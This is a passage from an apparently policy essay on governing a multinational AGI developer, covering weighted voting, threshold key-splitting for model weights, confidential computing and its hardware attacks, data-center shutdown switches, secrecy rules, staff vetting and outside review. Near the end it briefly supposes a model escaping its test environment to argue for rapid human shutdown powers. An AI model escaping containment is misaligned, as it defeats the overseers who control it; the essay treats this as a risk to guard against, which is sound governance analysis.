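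It is harder to say who could carry one. Forethought gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which is correct only if all the equity counts toward the total. But companies cannot vote, and neither, it seems, can countries that receive free equity without joining, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership. The result depends on what the treaty does with shares that carry no vote:

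| Shares in the total | Total | Two thirds | What the US needs besides its own 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, if every share can vote | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 more |
| All equity, if only the founders can vote | 100 | 66.7 | All eight other founders |
| Founders, plus states that have bought the whole 23 percent | 90 | 60 | 8 more |
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | Nothing |

The second and fourth rows could both describe the organization's first day, before anyone but the founders had bought shares. If all equity counts, the founders together hold 67 percent and need 66.7 percent, so any one founder could block a major decision. If only shares with votes count, the United States holds 78 percent, which is enough to make major decisions alone. It would keep that power until other states had bought more than 11 percent of the equity.

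The United States would still need five other founders to pass the second test. But Forethought's draft treaty, in an appendix, leaves that test out. Under the draft, if only voting shares counted, the United States could release a model's weights or amend the treaty on the first day without any ally's support. The omission is probably an oversight, but it would be serious in a real treaty.

The original Intelsat had a clearer rule. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members. If members could not agree within 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 percent from the others. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could not block those decisions forever. A new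 treaty could likewise state how many votes the United States needs from other members.

Intelsat's members later renegotiated, and from 1973 the American share could not exceed 40 percent. Forethought also wants its first treaty to be temporary, to be replaced by a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The allies might be wrong to wait for the permanent treaty this time, because a state that already controlled AGI would have little reason to give up votes.

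The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. Forethought's list includes choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model and setting limits on its goals. It does not include appointing the people who run security or operate the computers, so the United States could apparently choose them by an ordinary vote.

### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes protecting the weights with encryption as well as votes. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decryption required six of the nine founders. The usual method is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Splitting the key is easier than splitting the weights, because the key is only a short random number. Anyone who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key.

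To take a smaller case, suppose the key is 12 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 12 + 5x. It gives each person one of the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two of them can redraw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where its height is the key, 12. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

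For six of nine, the computer uses a curve with five random coefficients:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and each founder receives the height of the curve at a different point from x = 1 to x = 9. Six heights are enough to work out the whole curve, but five leave every possible key equally likely, as long as the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. The founders can also create their parts jointly, so that nobody ever holds the complete key.

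No government could open the file alone, and no particular government would be needed to open it. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, for example, 28 do not include the United States. Any four founders could block access by refusing to take part, and the group could lose three parts without losing the model.

This arrangement does not fit the voting rules very well. The United States could veto a decision to release the weights, but six of its allies could still decrypt them. American negotiators would probably ask for a second layer of encryption that only the United States could remove. That would let the United States block use of the stored file, but not open it alone.

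### The copy in the computer's memory

Secret sharing protects a file in storage, but to run a large model at a useful speed, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. Suppose six founders approve the use of a model at a data center in Virginia, and an administrator acting for the American government then copies the weights from the machines' memory. The American government now has the weights, even though the founders' nine parts of the key are still safe.

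The problem starts even earlier, because the weights are not yet encrypted when training produces them. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to do the training, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their engineers would handle the weights before any founder received part of a key. All three companies are in the United States or have an American parent, which would make them obvious targets for pressure from one member's security service.

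Chip companies offer a partial solution called confidential computing. The processor encrypts what it keeps in memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. The founders could release the key to the weights only to chips whose attestations showed software that every founder had inspected. That software might let the model answer questions but have no function for exporting the weights. In principle, even the owner of the building could not then read them.

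Around the end of 2024, Brundage reported that people generally considered this impractical for the most advanced models, because a full-sized model would not fit in the protected parts of a chip. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has since extended the protection to groups of linked chips, which removes much of that difficulty. But in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which are statements that a machine is secure. They could then forge attestations, including for a machine with Nvidia's protected chips. On AMD machines they recovered keys belonging to software that the processor was supposed to protect.

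The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host state has. On this evidence, confidential computing can currently stop a curious employee of a cloud company but not the host's security service. The members would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies each chip and is usually American. Brundage wants governments to push for more secure chips, and Petropoulos and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware among the subjects their institution should research, so neither treats the problem as solved.

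The organization could already take simpler precautions, such as limiting how much data can leave a building. If a model's weights filled 2,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte could leave each hour, sending them out would take 83 days. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. These limits would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or replacing the equipment that enforces them, so staff from several member states would need to jointly guard that equipment and approve any work on it.

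### Data centers in several countries

Forethought would put half the project's computers in the United States and half in other founding states. This would protect the allies from losing access if the United States closed its sites to them, but it would not stop a member from taking the weights, because one site may be enough to run the whole model. In Juijn and colleagues' design, each campus could train a leading model alone, so each could hold all the weights.

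A stolen copy would also be more useful to some members than to others. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. If the United States took a model and lost every foreign site, it could still run the model in its own private data centers, whereas New Zealand would have almost nowhere to run it.

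The members could instead divide the running model so that no country had all of it. For example, computers in Ohio could hold the first half of its layers and computers in the Netherlands the second half. For each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, a signal would then have to cross the Atlantic and return, which takes about a tenth of a second. That would add about 100 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens and nearly three hours to a task that needs 100,000. The system could work on many requests at once, so the delay might be acceptable for jobs that can wait.

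Training would suffer more. Juijn and colleagues warn that spreading chips across all the participating countries would make it unacceptably inefficient, because the chips have to exchange data at very high speed. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful and point to a British-French project on distributed training, but they expect concentrated computers to keep some advantage. Using several sites is therefore practical today, but training a leading model that no single site ever holds is still mostly a research problem.

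### Shutdown switches

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding state switches that could shut down the data centers. It does not explain whether one leader could act alone. If each of nine governments had a 5 percent chance per year of using its switch by mistake or as a threat, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be 1 − (0.95)⁹, or about 37 percent. If six had to agree, they might be too slow to stop a seizure. A reasonable compromise would let any founder shut down the data centers for two days and require six to extend the shutdown.

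A host that wanted to keep the computers running could also disconnect the switch. A safer design would be a chip that stops unless it receives new permission, signed by six founders, every week. Cutting the connection would then shut the chip down. Nobody sells leading AI chips that work this way, and Nvidia has opposed the general idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches and should not, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

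Even a perfect switch would not affect a copy running elsewhere. These tools could make it difficult for a member to take a model secretly, but they would not stop a host willing to send in soldiers. Brundage's more realistic aim is for the world to be confident that nobody can remove the weights without "a highly visible series of decisions" involving many people.

If a member openly took a model, its partners would need a way to punish it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential for making the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany are important suppliers elsewhere in the chip supply chain. These countries could cut off a member that broke the treaty. The threat might deter a government that planned years ahead, but the chips it already had would keep working.

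### Leaks, treaties and private companies

Forethought accepts that having more participants could make security harder, and Urenco's loss of a German centrifuge design through a Dutch subcontractor supports this worry. But a state can be a member without holding a copy of the model. If each copy had the same 2 percent annual risk we invented for the electricity-grid example, nine full copies would have a 17 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. A thief who needed six of the nine parts of a key would succeed about once in 200 million years if the risks to each part were independent. They would not be, because one software flaw could expose several parts at once. The running model would also have a 2 percent risk, so the total would be slightly above 2 percent.

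That works well for weights but less well for ideas, since engineers from nine countries will remember how they trained the model. Brundage suggests giving each team only some of the project's methods, but he worries that too much separation would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

Some critics would prefer a binding treaty that stops anyone from building the most dangerous systems. eva b, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarizes a paper that urges middle powers to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, through such a treaty, without waiting for the superpowers to join. Earlier work by the same writers describes the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its independence after winning the AI race. The allies in Forethought's proposal would be making a version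 of that bet, with some votes and parts of the key to improve their odds.

If a ban worked, it would protect better than any key, because there would be no model to steal. But it would eventually need the superpowers to take part, and it would not give the members a model to use. Forethought's proposal combines a ban with a shared project. Members would need permission and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project. This would reduce the number of places a dangerous model could leak from, but it would make the project more valuable to capture, because members would have no legal rival to turn to. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved, because smaller models could become just as dangerous.

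The last objection is that private companies with shareholders in many countries would do as well. Competing companies give customers a choice, and if one is captured or badly run, others remain. They also hire faster than public bodies. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend the legal form used by EuroHPC, a supercomputing body, but they cite EU auditors who found that it managed to recruit only 21 more people in 2023 and ended the year with 36 staff. Forethought also counts bureaucracy and concentrated power among its main doubts about choosing a joint project over well-regulated private development.

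But a Norwegian pension fund that owns shares in an American AI company holds no part of the key and has no say when the American government asks for access. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country relying on foreign models could lose service or receive weaker versions. Choosing among several suppliers helps little if they all obey the same government. Private ownership therefore protects well against a badly run developer but poorly against the developer's home government. In Forethought's plan, private companies would still do the building, so allies would gain little over ordinary shareholders unless the treaty also gave them people inside the data centers and a real say in who ran them.

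## Who should decide what is secret and who may see it?

Splitting a key protects a model, but the organization would also produce papers, tests and reports every week. Someone would have to decide which to publish, which to restrict, and who could read the restricted ones. A government that made those decisions alone could dominate the organization without copying the weights.

### Five rules for one result

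Suppose a shared AI developer with twelve members finds a faster way to search computer code for errors. Software companies could use the method to fix their products, and criminals could use it to break into them.

If the treaty copied Euratom's Article 24, any one member could demand secrecy. Under originator control, whoever supplied the information would decide. That works for a secret Japan brings to the project, but all twelve members produced this method together, so the treaty would have to name an originator. If anyone who supplied chips or training data counted as an originator, one large supplier could control most of what the organization discovered.

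The members could also vote. If each had one vote, seven of the twelve would have to vote for secrecy. If votes were weighted by equity, as in Forethought's plan, the United States could hold a majority by itself. The treaty could instead give the decision to an independent board of technical specialists, who would judge how much harm the method could do. Secrecy could also lapse on a set date unless somebody renewed it. An expiry rule would have to be combined with one of the others, because somebody must impose the secrecy and decide whether to renew it.

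A simple model shows how much the voting threshold matters. As in the Euratom example, assume that each member independently has a 10 percent chance of asking for secrecy, even though the method is harmless. With twelve members, the any-member rule classifies 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent, of harmless results. A majority rule needs at least seven requests. The chance of exactly k requests is

C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ

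where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of twelve. Adding this up for k from 7 to 12 gives about 0.005 percent, or one harmless result in 20,000. A single originator would classify 10 percent. If four states counted as originators and each could insist on secrecy, they would classify 34 percent.

Requiring unanimity for release makes it hard to correct a mistaken decision to keep a result secret. If each member agrees to a release with probability 0.9, all twelve agree only 28 percent of the time. About 51 percent of harmless results would then still be secret after one attempt to release them. The real figure would probably be higher, since a government that asked for secrecy is likely to refuse a later release.

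The least realistic assumption is that members vote independently. If all twelve always agreed, every rule would classify 10 percent of harmless results. If they voted in four blocs of three, the any-member rule would classify 34 percent and the majority rule about 0.4 percent, which is still a large gap.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting looks excellent in this model only because the result is harmless. Suppose instead that the result is dangerous, and that each member has a 30 percent chance of recognizing this and asking for secrecy.

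| Requests needed for secrecy | Harmless results kept secret | Dangerous results kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 99% |
| 2 | 34% | 91% |
| 3 | 11% | 75% |
| 4 | 3% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 4% |

A seven-vote majority would publish 96 percent of the dangerous results. In the worst case, one member's intelligence service has seen a hostile state use a similar method against hospitals but cannot explain how it knows without exposing a source. The member asks its partners to trust it and is outvoted eleven to one.

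Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several well-meaning parties can each take a step alone, the step is taken more often than is best, because only one of them has to misjudge it. They propose a principle that would discourage acting alone. Their argument is a strong reason not to let any single member publish a result. But a member that can impose secrecy alone is also acting unilaterally, so by the same reasoning Euratom's rule would produce too much secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses this point. Needless secrecy is usually the less serious mistake, provided the rules allow it to be lifted.

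A technical board could release fewer dangerous results and withhold fewer harmless ones if its members were better judges than governments. Suppose it has seven experts, each with an 80 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous result and a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless result for a dangerous one. If four votes are enough to keep a result secret, the board withholds 97 percent of dangerous results and only 0.3 percent of harmless ones. These figures assume that the experts are this accurate and that their mistakes are independent. Seven people who trained in the same laboratory, or who all relied on one government's evidence, would tend to make the same mistakes.

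Fewer people also need to see the secret when a board decides. Governments cannot vote sensibly on a result without learning something about it, and what they learn may be enough to reproduce it. Under the invented assumption that each holder has a 2 percent chance of leaking the secret in a year, informing twelve governments creates a 22 percent chance of at least one leak that year.

Expiry dates help because people learn more over time. Suppose one member's request keeps a result secret for six months, and three members must then ask to extend the secrecy. If nobody changes their mind, 11 percent of harmless results and 75 percent of dangerous ones stay secret. But if discussion raises each member's chance of recognizing a real danger to 50 percent, the same rule keeps 98 percent of dangerous results secret. A lone member that sees a danger therefore has six months to convince two others,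 which will probably be harder for a member that only wants to protect its own companies.

### Galileo's open and restricted services

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a shared project with two levels of access. Anyone can use its Open Service for free. It also has an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, says this signal is designed to be more robust.

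The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) sets the rules for Galileo's encrypted service. Every member state has a right to unlimited and uninterrupted access worldwide. Each state decides which of its people and organizations may use the signal and for what. If Spain wants its coast guard to have receivers, a Spanish authority gets the keys from Galileo's security center and passes them on. Spain does not need Germany's permission, but it must follow common minimum standards.

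The system is weaker against a careless member. The Commission can inspect a national authority and recommend changes. If the authority has not complied after three months, the Commission informs the Parliament and the Council and proposes "appropriate measures". The decision warns that a breach by one user could affect others.

A Security Accreditation Board decides whether the systems are safe enough to use. Accreditation is a formal approval. EUSPA's *Decision on the security rules for protecting EU Classified Information* defines it, for computer networks, as permission to handle classified information in real use. The board also approves satellite launches and ground stations, and authorizes companies to make receivers for the encrypted signal. It does not decide which documents are secret. The nearest equivalent to this board at a shared AI developer would decide whether a model could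 run in a particular data center, but the same procedures could be used to classify results.

The European Union's 2021 space regulation requires the board to decide independently of the Commission and of the agency's managers. Qualified professionals with security clearances must prepare and take its decisions, but only the member states' representatives, one from each state, can vote. The board is therefore independent of the people who run Galileo, but hardly independent of governments. Its members sign a promise to act in the board's interest, but this may have little effect when officials in their own ministry feel strongly about a decision.

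Its voting rules are more useful as a model. According to EUSPA's *Rules of Procedure of the European Union Space Programme Security Accreditation Board* (2025), members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they use the EU's qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Blocking a decision takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy could not do it alone, although they have nearly half of the EU's people. The Commission attends without a vote, as does Norway on the parts of the program it has joined. Only states that have set up an authority to manage the encrypted service can vote on matters concerning it.

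The board can also approve a draft by silence. The chair sets a deadline, and the decision passes unless a member objects in writing and gives reasons. One objection stops the procedure and forces the chair to consult the members, but the chair can then put the matter to a vote, so a single state cannot block the decision indefinitely.

The rules also address the problem of joint results by treating the chair as the originator of the board's documents, so no state can claim them as its own. The chair acts on the board's behalf and under its supervision. The members elect the chair for two years, renewable once, normally by a two-thirds majority. EUSPA's *EU Space SAB* explains that the staff who prepare the board's decisions report to the chair. A separate body of member states manages the encryption keys used in flight. A shared AI developer could copy all these arrangements fairly easily.

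### Britain's loss of access

Britain's departure from the EU raised the question of what happens when a state that helped build a restricted system leaves. Besch (2018), in *A hitchhiker’s guide to Galileo and Brexit*, reports, from industry figures, that Britain had paid about 12 percent of Galileo's annual budget since 2003 and received about 15 percent of the contracts by value. A British subsidiary of the Canadian company CGI was developing the encryption for the restricted service.

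Under the 2011 rules, adopted while Britain was a member, an outside state needs two agreements to use the encrypted signal, one on protecting classified information and one on access. The access agreement may let the state's companies make receivers, but never the security modules inside them. The Commission also added a clause to new contracts letting it cancel them without penalty if the supplier was no longer based in the EU, which kept British companies from winning work even before Britain left.

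The UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018 argued that access to the signal was not enough. Britain also wanted to make its own security modules, see all the information it needed to check the system, and attend the accreditation board. Britain accepted that it would no longer attend ordinary program meetings or help evaluate other countries' encryption products. Guto Bebb, a defense minister, told a House of Commons committee that unrestricted access to the signal was a red line.

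Both Britain and the Commission had a case. A military that relies on a signal to guide its weapons needs to know that nobody has tampered with the signal or can switch it off. The Commission did not want an essential part of the system to depend on a country outside the EU. It had written that British involvement in discussions about the system's future "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of Galileo. LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) describes a color-coded chart that EU officials prepared to show how Britain's demands conflicted with the rules for outsiders.

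British officials suspected that the EU also wanted British companies' business. Besch notes that the French company Thales was trying to buy CGI's British encryption expertise so that it could bid for the contracts. She thought the EU was shortsighted to treat independence from Britain as a security goal, since British and European security interests were almost identical. Her argument is reasonable for 2018, but it is difficult to write a treaty rule that depends on guessing who will still be an ally in twenty years.

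Prime Minister Theresa May announced on November 30, 2018 that Britain would withdraw from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system (DW's *Post-Brexit UK won't use EU's Galileo satellites*, 2018). Britain's cybersecurity center and defense ministry had concluded that using the encrypted signals would not be in the country's interests unless it had been fully involved in developing them (the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo*, 2018). British phones still use the open signals, but the government has no access to the encrypted service, and British industry can no longer help develop the system (Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*).

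The University of Leicester's *UK-EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* proposes that Britain regain Galileo user rights by accepting EU security oversight, and cites Norway's arrangements as a model. In 2018, however, Norway still had no access agreement, even though it helped pay for Galileo and already had a security agreement with the EU. Britain and the EU signed a broader security partnership in May 2025, but according to Parzonka's *Challenges to defence cooperation between the EU and the United Kingdom* (2026), it had produced no tangible results a year later.

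The founders of a shared AI developer should therefore agree on the terms of departure before anyone wants to leave, and identify which secrets a departing member could still use. The EU can stop giving Britain keys, but it can't make British engineers forget how they designed the encryption. Members could share keys and safety filters quite widely, because these are easy to change. They should be much more careful with training methods, which are harder to change, and with models, which keep working once copied.

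### Who clears the staff?

Classification rules are of little use if one government chooses the people who apply them. There are four main ways to organize security clearances.

| Who vets | Who can exclude a scientist | Who can most easily place an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist's own state | That state | That state |
| The host state | The host, whatever the scientist's nationality | The host |
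| Several states jointly | Any of them, if one objection is enough | A state whose agent the others fail to recognize |
| The organization itself | Its security office | Whoever controls that office |

A person's own state is well placed to vet her because it has most of the records, including those of her criminal convictions, her debts and perhaps her friends. But if its opinion is binding, as at Euratom, the state can end the career of a scientist whose politics it dislikes. It can also clear one of its own intelligence officers, and the other members have to accept the clearance.

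Vetting by the host state would be the worst choice for shared control, although it would be simpler because one service would apply one standard to everybody. The host already controls the police, the electricity supply and the border, and vetting would also let it decide which of its partners' experts could enter the most sensitive rooms.

The number of objections required matters as much in joint vetting as in classifying results. Suppose three states review each candidate, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to an honest scientist. If one objection is enough to exclude her, she has a 14 percent chance of losing the job. If all twelve members review her, the chance is 46 percent. With three reviewers, requiring two objections reduces the chance to 0.7 percent, but also makes it easier to place an agent. The state that sent the agent will not object, so both of the other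 reviewers must. If each has a 30 percent chance of recognizing the agent, there is a 9 percent chance that both will object. If one objection were enough, the chance of excluding the agent would be 51 percent.

Another drawback of joint vetting is that more governments receive each clearance file. A file may describe a person's illnesses, debts and affairs, which a foreign intelligence service could use to blackmail her or recruit her as a spy.

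An organization that vets its own staff can apply one standard to every nationality and notice how people behave at work. Khan's employers learned more from colleagues who saw him taking notes than from any check made when he was hired. But an international organization keeps no criminal records and has no informants of its own, so it still has to ask governments for information. If a former intelligence officer from one member state ran the security office, that state could gain most of the advantages a host state gets from vetting staff.

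The safest combination would probably let the organization decide who gets access, with advice from the person's own state. For the few people with access to weights or working attacks, two other states chosen by lot could check a shortened file. A single objection would suspend access at once, but the objecting state would have to give its reasons to a small panel of cleared judges from other countries, who would decide whether to exclude the scientist permanently. This would protect scientists better than the Americans at UNESCO, who had to sue after losing their jobs during the loyalty checks of the 1950s.

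No clearance system will catch every spy, so the organization should also require two people of different nationalities for the most sensitive tasks. If 2 percent of staff were secretly working for some government, the chance that both people in a random pair were spies would be about 0.04 percent. Those two would also have to work together to defeat the rule, which is less likely if they come from different countries.

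Clearances are also a poor guide to commercial loyalties. Galileo's accreditation board makes its members declare their jobs, investments and outside funding in the field, including the interests of close relatives, and update the declaration every year. An AI developer would need a similar rule, because a scientist with no connection to any spy agency might still own shares in a company that would profit from keeping a result secret.

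### A mixed system and its cost in time

No single rule limits both leaks and domination well, so the treaty should use different rules at different stages. Members should keep originator control over the secrets they bring, because otherwise they will not bring them. Any member should be able to stop publication of the organization's own results for 30 days by sending a written reason to a technical board. The board would then publish the result or restrict it for up to a year, and each restriction would lapse unless the board renewed it. Each state could have at most one national on the board, and the chair would count as the originator of joint results. If three members appealed, the council would have another 30 days to overrule the board by a two-thirds vote, with one vote per member.

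Members should share a single 30-day stop per result. Otherwise twelve governments could block a paper for a year by taking turns, and one government could do the same with help from friendly ones. The stop should never delay a warning to the maker of flawed software.

Under this system, a dominant member could delay a result for a month on its own, but would have to persuade specialists from other countries if it wanted a longer delay. Only the board and its staff would know the secret unless there was an appeal, and even then the council could usually work from a summary. Governments would have to accept that their own organization knew things it had not told them. That would be the hardest part to negotiate, especially with a state that paid for most of the computers.

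It would also be slow. An ordinary paper that nobody objected to could appear at once, but a disputed one might take three months if the board needed 30 days to decide, and rivals could publish the same finding first. The founders could shorten each stage, but a board with a week to judge an unfamiliar technique will make more mistakes or rely on whichever government sent the best briefing.

The evidence from Galileo on speed is mixed. Its accreditation board takes around 200 decisions a year, probably many of them in writing, since it needs to hold only three ordinary meetings a year and normally announces them 20 days ahead. Galileo began its first services in 2016, but its encrypted service was still approaching initial operation in July 2026, according to *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (Mitchell, 2026). *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips*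 (Wall) had earlier reported that the satellites and ground equipment were ready but some paperwork was not. This does not prove that the board caused the delay. Brexit may also have contributed, as Britain had warned in 2018 that losing its companies could delay Galileo by up to three years.

The Commission evidently thinks accreditation could go faster. In April 2026 it proposed a new law, circulated by the Council of the European Union, that would let it ask the board for a decision within three months in justified cases. If the board did not answer in time, its silence would count as approval. The board would also need the Commission's written consent to meet without it, and would have to give it the documents from any such meeting. The board would still decide by its members' votes, but the Commission, which is responsible for getting Galileo running, would have more power over the people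 who check whether it is safe.

A deadline is sensible, because otherwise a board can block something by never deciding. But automatic approval rewards whoever can keep the board busy or withhold information until time runs out. For an AI developer, what happens after a missed deadline should depend on what is at stake. The organization could publish a safety paper if the board missed its deadline, but weights or a working attack should stay restricted, and the question of releasing them should go to the council for a recorded vote.

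If a model escaped from its test environment on a Saturday night, the director on duty would need to cut off access immediately, without asking anyone. The treaty should let the director on duty restrict access for a few days, but not widen it. A mistaken shutdown would waste computing time and annoy twelve governments, but they could reverse it the following Monday.

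## Who could check an organization whose work is partly secret?

The technical board in that mixed system would work in private. If it restricted a report because an experiment had failed or a director had ignored a warning, very few people would know, and most of them would work for the organization.

Originator control and treaty immunity could stop parliaments and courts from checking the organization, as in the grid-laboratory example, and classification would stop everyone else except the member governments, which own it.

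Courts have accepted the immunity, sometimes on the condition that the people suing have another way to bring their claim. Waite and Kennedy, two programmers whom outside companies had placed at the European Space Agency's center in Darmstadt, tried to sue the agency, but the German courts refused to hear them. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had not violated their right to a court, largely because the agency had an appeals board they could have used. The European Court has not always required such an alternative. In 2013 it rejected a case from relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who wanted to sue the United Nations in the Netherlands and had no other tribunal to go to.

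The existing checks differ in what they can read and what they can order:

| Check | What it can read | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Some classified files, usually through a few members | Nothing directly, but it can sue |
| EU courts | Secret evidence that a party hands over | Annulment of a decision, or damages |
| Staff tribunals | The organization's file, but seldom a government's | Cancellation of a staff decision, or compensation |
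| The chemical weapons organization's disputes commission | Evidence about a leak that divides a state and the organization | Little by itself, since it reports to the members |

### Parliaments and borrowed secrets

A dispute in Germany tested how far originator control binds a parliament. In 2014 the Bundestag opened an inquiry into American surveillance. The inquiry learned that the NSA had given Germany's foreign intelligence service long lists of search terms, such as telephone numbers and email addresses, to look for in the communications it intercepted. Some of the terms belonged to European targets. The inquiry asked for the lists, but the government refused because the United States had not agreed to release them.

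Instead, the government let one person, the retired federal judge Kurt Graulich, read the lists. He wrote a public report and a secret one in 2015. Opposition members went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them in October 2016. The judges accepted that the lists fell within parliament's right to evidence, but gave more weight to the government's need to keep its partners' trust. Although the United States was not a party to the case, its refusal was enough to keep the German parliament from reading about the conduct of a German agency.

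The European Parliament has agreements with the Council of the EU on access to classified files. A 2002 agreement lets the Council show sensitive security and defense documents to the Parliament's president and a five-member special committee. Sharing information from an outside state still requires that state's consent. A 2014 agreement covers other subjects and more members. However, reading a Secret document requires a security clearance, so an opposition politician may need approval from the ministers she is trying to check.

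The European Parliament can go to court if the Council tells it too little. In July 2011 the Council approved an agreement with Mauritius on handing over suspected pirates, but did not send the text to the Parliament until October. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision because the treaty required the Council to inform the Parliament immediately and fully. The Court left the agreement itself in effect. If the council of a shared AI developer only promised to keep parliaments "appropriately informed", without a treaty duty to do so, judges would have much less to enforce.

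### What judges can do with a file they cannot see

The EU froze the money of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. He received a short summary of the accusations but no evidence. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling in his favor. It held that judges must be able to check that evidence supports at least one of the reasons given. A government may refuse to hand over secret evidence, but the judges will then decide on what they have. In Kadi's case they had nothing that supported the accusations.

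This is a clever answer to secrecy because the judges did not need to force anyone to disclose a file. It works when an authority has acted against a person and has to defend the decision. It would do little if a shared AI developer hid a failed safety test, because nobody outside the organization would have a decision to challenge.

Since 2016 the EU's General Court has also had special rules for evidence that affects security. It can read such evidence without immediately giving it to the other side, and decide whether to disclose it, order a summary, or, if strictly necessary, rely on it without disclosing it. The EU's courts can review EU institutions and Euratom because the member states gave them that power. CERN and NATO have no comparable court that outsiders can use, and a shared developer would have none unless its founders wrote one into the treaty.

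Employees can bring complaints to staff tribunals. The tribunal that ruled for the UNESCO employees in 1955 could order a remedy because the organization's director had made the decision. A withdrawn security clearance is harder to challenge. Suppose Portugal withdraws the clearance of an engineer at a shared developer, and the developer dismisses her because she can no longer enter the laboratory. The tribunal can ask whether the developer followed its rules and looked for other work for her. It has no authority over Portugal, so it cannot restore the clearance or make the Portuguese security service explain why it was withdrawn.

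An engineer would have to sue in her own country, where the courts may be able to see more of the evidence. Václav Regner, a senior official in the Czech defense ministry, lost his clearance in 2006 over an intelligence report he was never allowed to read. The Czech courts read the whole report and upheld the decision. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to seven, that his trial had been fair, mainly because independent judges had seen everything, though it thought they could have told him a little more. The dissent is understandable, because Regner could not answer an accusation he did not know. Even this limited protection depended on national judges who had power over the national file. An engineer whose case is split between a tribunal in one country and a security service in another could easily get less protection.

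### The chemical weapons organization

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories and military sites for its 193 members, so it holds many commercial and military secrets. Its treaty has an annex on confidentiality, and states mark what they submit at one of three levels, the highest being "OPCW Highly Protected". Inspectors collect only the information their task requires, and members still routinely receive the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. The treaty's purpose therefore limits what can be kept secret, and a similar limit would be worth adopting for a shared AI developer.

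If someone leaks confidential information, the Director-General must investigate, can discipline staff, and in serious cases may waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organization is not liable for what its staff leak. A dispute between a state and the organization over a breach goes to a commission of twenty people, four from each of the organization's regional groups. No dispute is publicly known to have reached the commission, either because the system has worked well or because states prefer to complain quietly to the Director-General.

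The commission deals with leaks that harm states, so it does not help an inspector who thinks the organization has suppressed evidence. In 2019, leaked internal documents showed that an inspector doubted that aircraft had dropped two gas cylinders found in Douma, Syria, after an attack that killed dozens of people. The organization investigated the leak and reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Its Director-General said they were not whistleblowers and had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views. In 2023 a separate team from the organization concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders.

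The later finding supports the organization on what happened in Douma. But the argument went on for years, partly because no independent body was cleared to read the evidence and say publicly whether the dissenting inspectors' objections had received a fair hearing. Governments that wanted to discredit the organization took advantage of the lack of independent review.

### One outsider's report on Anthropic

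AI companies have begun to let a chosen outsider read their secrets and report on them, as Germany did with Graulich. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw internal benchmark scores and data on computing, staff and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

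Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top of the page that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

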